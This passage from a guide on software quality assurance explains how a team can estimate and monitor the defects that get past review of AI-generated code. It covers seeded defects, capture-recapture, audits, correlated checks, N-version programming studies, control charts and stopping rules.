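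Companies should also examine their systems before attributing a failure to human error. GeekWire reports that Amazon attributed an earlier disruption to its cloud business, in December 2025, to a user who had misconfigured access controls. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, which may be true but doesn't explain why one wrong setting could cause a disruption. Its statement about the retail outages was more useful on this point, because the company acknowledged that its systems had let a user's error spread too far.

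Sometimes nobody on the team can understand a change well enough to sign off on it, perhaps because an agent has rewritten the whole controller at once. Adding more signatures won't help, but the team can ask for the work in smaller parts, bring in an expert, or add an independent safeguard such as the float switch. If none of these is possible, the change shouldn't go into use.

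## Measuring what gets through and monitoring the pipeline

A team can organise its reviews well and still not know how many defects they miss, because nobody has a list of the defects in accepted changes. The team has to estimate that number, and most methods tend to make a pipeline look better than it is.

### Planting known defects

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant defects and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose someone outside the invented tank team's review process adds 20 defects to changes over ten weeks, and the reviewers find 14. The estimated detection rate is 14/20, or 70%.

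With only 20 seeds, the measured rate depends partly on chance. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true rate in at least 95% of such experiments, runs from about 46% to 88%. The team would need about 320 seeds to narrow it to five percentage points either side of the measured rate.

The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many natural defects escaped. If the reviewers found 140 natural defects in the same ten weeks, and that was 70% of the total, there were 200 in all and 60 escaped. Across the interval for the detection rate, the number of escapes would range from about 19 to about 166.

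A bigger weakness is that seeded defects may be easier to find than natural ones. A tool can easily seed a defect by swapping a plus for a minus, but a natural defect like the word "both" can be harder to spot because it sits in a clear sentence and agrees with the code and the tests. If the reviewers find 70% of the seeds but only 40% of the natural defects, their 140 finds mean that 210 natural defects escaped, not the 60 estimated from the seeds. The choice of seeds also matters, since success rates in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues varied widely between defects.

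The best defects to seed are probably ones that the team's own reviews have missed before. Even these leave out the kinds of defect that nobody has noticed yet.

Planting all 20 deliberate defects, or seeds, in one week would double the usual number of defects. People find more targets when targets are common, so the measured detection rate would probably be too high. Planting two a week is safer. Reviewers should know that seeding happens, but not where, and a gate should block the release of any change that still contains a seed.

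### Comparing two reviewers

When two people review an artefact separately, *capture-recapture* can estimate how many defects it contains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a later catch.

Suppose an engineer finds 12 defects in a long specification for the tank, a plant operator finds 10, and six are on both lists. The engineer found six of the operator's ten, which suggests that the engineer finds about 60% of what is there. If 12 defects are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

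estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different defects, so about four remain. This estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 12 if they had found four defects in common, and one if they had found eight.

The formula also assumes that every defect is equally easy to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture-recapture models into four types by whether reviewers differ in skill and whether defects differ in difficulty. The simple formula allows only for differences in skill. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious defects, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low.

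Suppose the specification has ten more defects that neither person can find because neither has the owner's ticket. The two lists and the estimate of 20 stay the same, but the true total is 30 and 14 defects remain undetected. An estimate based on two AI reviewers with shared blind spots would be too low for the same reason.

More complicated models can account for some defects being harder to find than others, but they need more reviewers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes capture-recapture as a way to decide whether an inspection can stop, and says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. The tank team can't put four people on each of 200 changes, but it could occasionally do so for an important specification and otherwise treat the estimate from two reviewers as a minimum.

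### Auditing accepted changes

An audit estimates the escape rate directly. An auditor thoroughly examines each change in a random sample of accepted changes, starting from the owner's request. The audit should be blind, meaning the auditor doesn't know who approved the change or what the earlier checks found.

A run of clean audits doesn't prove that the defect rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *k* clean audits in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. A rate is hard to believe once that chance falls below 5%, and for small rates this leads to the *rule of three*:

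highest believable defect rate ≈ 3/*k*

Fifty clean audits therefore support only a claim that the rate is below 6%. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 clean audits to claim a rate below 0.85%, the threshold below which checking is no longer worthwhile under the cost formula. At 20 audits a week and 30 minutes each, the tank team would need nearly 18 weeks and 176 hours.

A single defect among the 352 audits would raise the number required to about 560. A good pipeline can easily fail this test. With a true defect rate of 0.5%, it would have only a 17% chance of passing 352 audits in a row. A test this strict is reasonable for the valve rule, but the team could accept a weaker claim for the weekly report. Sixty clean audits would show that fewer than 5% of the report changes are defective.

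The team should audit edits to reports separately from changes to valve logic, which can cause an overflow. A random sample of all changes might contain hundreds of report edits and almost no valve logic, so finding no errors in it would be little evidence that the valve logic is safe.

Auditors also miss defects. If an auditor finds only half of them, 352 clean audits support a claim that the defect rate is at most 1.7%, not 0.85%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) addresses this problem and notes that recording which defects two inspectors both found should make the estimate more precise. This record can't correct for defects that both inspectors are certain to miss, so the auditor still needs the ticket.

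### Several checks in a row

Most pipelines have more than one check. Multiplying the checks' miss rates underestimates how many defects get through if the checks tend to miss the same ones. Suppose 10% of the tank team's changes are defective, and its tests find 60% of the defects, an AI reviewer finds 50% and a human reviewer finds 60%. The number of defects that get past all three depends on how much their misses overlap.

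| Overlap between the checks | Still defective after tests, AI review and human review | Escapes in 200 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 4%, 2%, 0.8% | 1.6 |
| The AI reviewer finds only what the tests find; the human's misses are independent | 4%, 4%, 1.6% | 3.2 |
| Neither reviewer finds anything that the tests missed | 4%, 4%, 4% | 8 |

The individual detection rates are the same in every row, so the team can't find out which row describes its pipeline by measuring each check separately. A team that assumed the checks were independent could be letting through five times as many defects as it thinks.

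Tests and an AI reviewer can also catch more defects together than they would if their misses were independent. A reviewer that finds half of all defects could, in principle, find every defect that the tests miss, though it is more likely to complement the tests if it has the owner's ticket.

To measure the overlap, the team can run all its checks on the same seeded defects, even after one check has found them. If the tests miss eight of 20 seeded defects, the important number is how many of those eight the reviewers find. Eight is a very small sample, so the team would have to collect results for months.

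### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known evidence against assuming that failures are independent comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting system picks the majority's answer. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with a trusted version's.

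The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed on each of two tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the reference point in the middle. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that compilers and tests may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

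Both explanations could apply to a series of checks. A defect may get past the tests because it is hard to detect, and the next reviewer then has the same difficulty. This is an analogy, since the experiment measured programs that failed together, not reviewers who missed the same fault.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who developed N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students who wrote the programs had followed no proper development method, the testing was inadequate, and the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also said that their own six-version experiment had found very few identical faults, with one matching pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

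Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also noted that a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had reached the same conclusion they had.

The reply comes from one side of the argument, but it is convincing on the narrow question of independence, because independence is a statistical claim and the critics offered no statistical test of it. The critics also claimed that a stricter development method would leave fewer shared faults. That may be true, but neither side had a controlled comparison of methods that could settle it.

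Extra versions reduced failures a great deal in the experiment, but far less than they would have if the programs had failed independently. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three, an improvement of roughly 18 times. With independent failures, the published counts imply an improvement of more than 600 times. The experiment is sometimes taken to mean that extra versions are useless, but its authors never said that.

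In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for systems that need very low failure rates. They also argue that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace an experiment.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile problem to AI agents. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

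Changing the tools didn't reliably prevent shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which had more than half of all the failures. At the 95th percentile, voting made almost no difference, with 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three. The remaining failures came from a mistake that many programs shared, which voting can't correct when most of the group makes it.

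*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 smaller problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions. Using different models to generate programs therefore has some value, although the evidence for using different models as reviewers is weak.

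### Issues that stay in the code

Another way to learn what gets through is to follow accepted code over time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 302,600 commits, or saved sets of edits, written with five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public GitHub projects. The researchers ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to identify the issues it introduced, then checked whether those issues remained in the latest version of the project.

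Of the 464,900 issues that could be tracked, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the code. That percentage is the share of issues of all kinds that remained, not a defect rate. Of all the issues that the commits introduced, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% security. Only about 9% of the commits introduced any issues, and these averaged 17 or 18 issues each.

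The study has no human comparison group, because people often use AI without leaving a trace and the researchers couldn't reliably identify purely human commits. It therefore can't show that AI-introduced issues last longer than others. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but, more worryingly, they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

The other 77% may not have been deliberate repairs. An issue counted as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for any reason. The search also covered side branches, so some of those issues may never have reached a project's main version. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 14% of the reported issues were false alarms and about 15% of the survival labels were wrong.

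An issue's age made little difference to whether it survived. Of the issues more than nine months old, 22.8% survived, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. The two groups come from different commits, so this doesn't prove that an issue's chance of surviving stays constant over time. But a team shouldn't assume that somebody will fix issues later.

### Records of how each artefact was made

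Liu and colleagues had to identify AI-written commits from account names, email addresses and notes that some tools attach. In a check of 99 commits, every identification was right, but the method can't find AI code without these marks. A team that controls its own pipeline can avoid this problem by keeping a provenance record of how each artefact came about.

| Part of the record | Entry for the tank's valve specification |
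|---|---|
| Request | Ticket 12, with its exact wording at the time |
| Generator | Model, exact version and settings |
| Input | Instructions, documents and tool results the model received |
| Checks | Name, version and result of each check |
| Review | Reviewer, time spent, tests run and anything left unchecked |
| Use | The tanks that run the resulting code, and since when |

The record is useful when somebody finds a defect. Once the team knows that one model turned "either" into "both", it can list every specification that model wrote from the same instructions and check those that mention redundant sensors, instead of searching every specification. Such records could also help settle disputes such as whether AI-written code caused Amazon's outages.

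Ron and colleagues kept a small version of this record, which listed the agent system, model and language for each program. They later used it to show which combinations shared failures. A team could do the same with its reviewers, if it uses the results to improve the process. If managers use the records to rank people, reviewers will probably start recording whatever looks best.

### Staged release and rollback

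In a staged release, a change goes to a small part of the plant first and reaches the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If the tank's owner has 20 tanks, the team might put a new controller on one tank for a week, then on five for a month, then on all of them.

Some faults appear only in production. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, and lists warning signs such as rising error rates between services and schema drift, where one program changes the layout of data that another expects. The surveyed technology leaders rated AI code above human code at review, yet a large majority of their organisations had at least one production failure linked to AI code in six months. New Relic has an interest in that result, but the signs are sensible to watch.

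A trial without problems proves little about rare conditions. If one sensor per tank fails each year, a one-week trial on one tank has about a 2% chance of including a failure. A four-week trial on five tanks has about a 32% chance. Rather than wait for a failure, an engineer should disconnect each sensor in turn during the trial, with an operator ready to close the valve by hand.

Rollback means returning to the previous version, and it works only if that version is still available and compatible with everything around it. A new controller may have changed the format of the stored level readings so that the old controller can't read them. The team should rehearse a rollback before the release. When rolling back, the team should also restore the matching specification and tests, or a coding agent may change the old code to fit the new ones. A rollback can't undo a fuel spill, so for the valve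 rule it is a poor substitute for checking beforehand.

### A control chart

A control chart helps a team distinguish a real change in quality from ordinary bad luck. Suppose that 2% of the tank team's 200 weekly changes normally need a repair or reversal within a week of release. That is four a week on average, but some weeks will have two and others seven. The standard deviation, a measure of this ordinary variation, is

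√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 2

A common rule sets the alarm three standard deviations above the average. Here that threshold is just under ten, so the team investigates any week with ten or more repairs.

The chart detects a moderate decline slowly. If the repair rate doubles to 4%, the average rises to eight a week, which is still below the alarm threshold. The chance of ten or more in any one week is only 28%, so the alarm takes 3.6 weeks on average to go off, and the chance that it doesn't go off for a whole month is about one in four. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold.

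| Repairs in a week that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 | 2.6 years | 3.6 weeks |
| 12 | 25 years | 9.3 weeks |

An alarm at eight seems better for this team. Two or three false alarms a year would take some hours to investigate, while each week at the doubled rate adds four defects, which take about 40 hours to deal with at ten hours each.

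A chart based on audits would be slower still. If the team audited 20 changes a week and 2% were defective, the same rule would set the alarm at three defects, and the alarm would take 23 weeks on average to detect a doubling of the defect rate. The repair chart reacts faster because it covers all 200 changes, but it counts only the faults that somebody notices. Neither chart would show the valve defect if the auditors didn't have the ticket.

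### When the model changes

All these estimates describe one combination of model, instructions, checks and reviewers. When the supplier updates the model, the estimates are no longer evidence about the team's current pipeline. Ron and colleagues warn that even repeating their experiment on another date would probably change the exact counts.

A better model can also lower the detection rate. Suppose the old model produced 15 easy and five hard defects a week, and reviewers found 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. On average, they found 14.5 of the 20, or about 73%, and 5.5 escaped. The new model produces four easy defects and six hard ones a week. The same reviewers, working just as carefully, now find 4.8 of the ten, or 48%, and 5.2 escape.

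Defects have halved and rejections have fallen by two-thirds, so the team's reports look excellent, but the number of escapes has hardly changed. If the team applied its old detection rate to the 4.8 defects found, it would estimate fewer than two escapes a week.

After an update, the team should reset the count of clean audits to zero and set a new baseline for the control chart. The old figures are still a reasonable first guess, but the team shouldn't use them to justify less checking. It can rerun its stored requests and seeded defects on the first day, which may reveal a large change. The team should repeat these steps for a new version of the AI reviewer, since the defects it misses may overlap differently with those the tests miss.

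Some suppliers may update a model without changing its name. To detect this, the team could run a small fixed set of requests every week and investigate if the pattern of results shifts, since a single different answer is weak evidence of an update.

### Signs that review is weakening

In Lijo's model, over-trust makes review faster and worse, so a fall in review time may be a warning, although many managers would welcome it. Most signs of weaker review can also have a harmless explanation, so the team needs a way to tell whether review has actually weakened.

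| Sign | Harmless explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of similar changes take less time | The changes have become easier to check | Detection rate for seeded defects |
| Reviewers reject fewer changes | The generator makes fewer defects | Escape rate in blind audits |
| Reviewers hardly ever disagree with the AI reviewer | The AI reviewer has improved | Seeds that the AI reviewer usually misses |
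| Approvals mention fewer test results | Automated gates now run those tests | The gates' own logs |

The comparisons should cover changes of similar size and risk. If the pipeline starts producing more edits to reports, the average review time will fall even though nobody has become less careful. One quick approval is also weak evidence of a careless review, because the reviewer may already know that part of the code well.

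### When to stop the pipeline

The team should write its stopping rules before it needs them, because a manager with a deadline can explain away almost any bad week. How strict to make them is a matter of judgement. For the tank, the following would be reasonable:

- Stop all releases of valve logic if anyone finds a single escaped defect that could cause an overflow.
- Stop releases of any kind if a required check didn't run, or if nobody can tell which model produced a change.
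- Pause the affected kind of change when the control chart sets off its alarm.
- Pause generation when more than ten changes are waiting for review.

The rule for valve logic requires a stop after one dangerous defect, because by the time a chart could confirm a rise in such defects, several would be running on the plant. One defect in the weekly report doesn't justify a stop.

Stopping releases does not remove defects that are already in use. An engineer has to find the affected tanks in the provenance records, then roll back the changes or close the tanks' inlet valves by hand. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to do this without asking the person whose work will be delayed.

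Before restarting the pipeline, the team should know how the defect got past each check and revise at least one check so that it would catch the same defect. The team can test the revision by planting the defect in a new change. If the team only reminds reviewers to be careful, the planted defect may well get through too.
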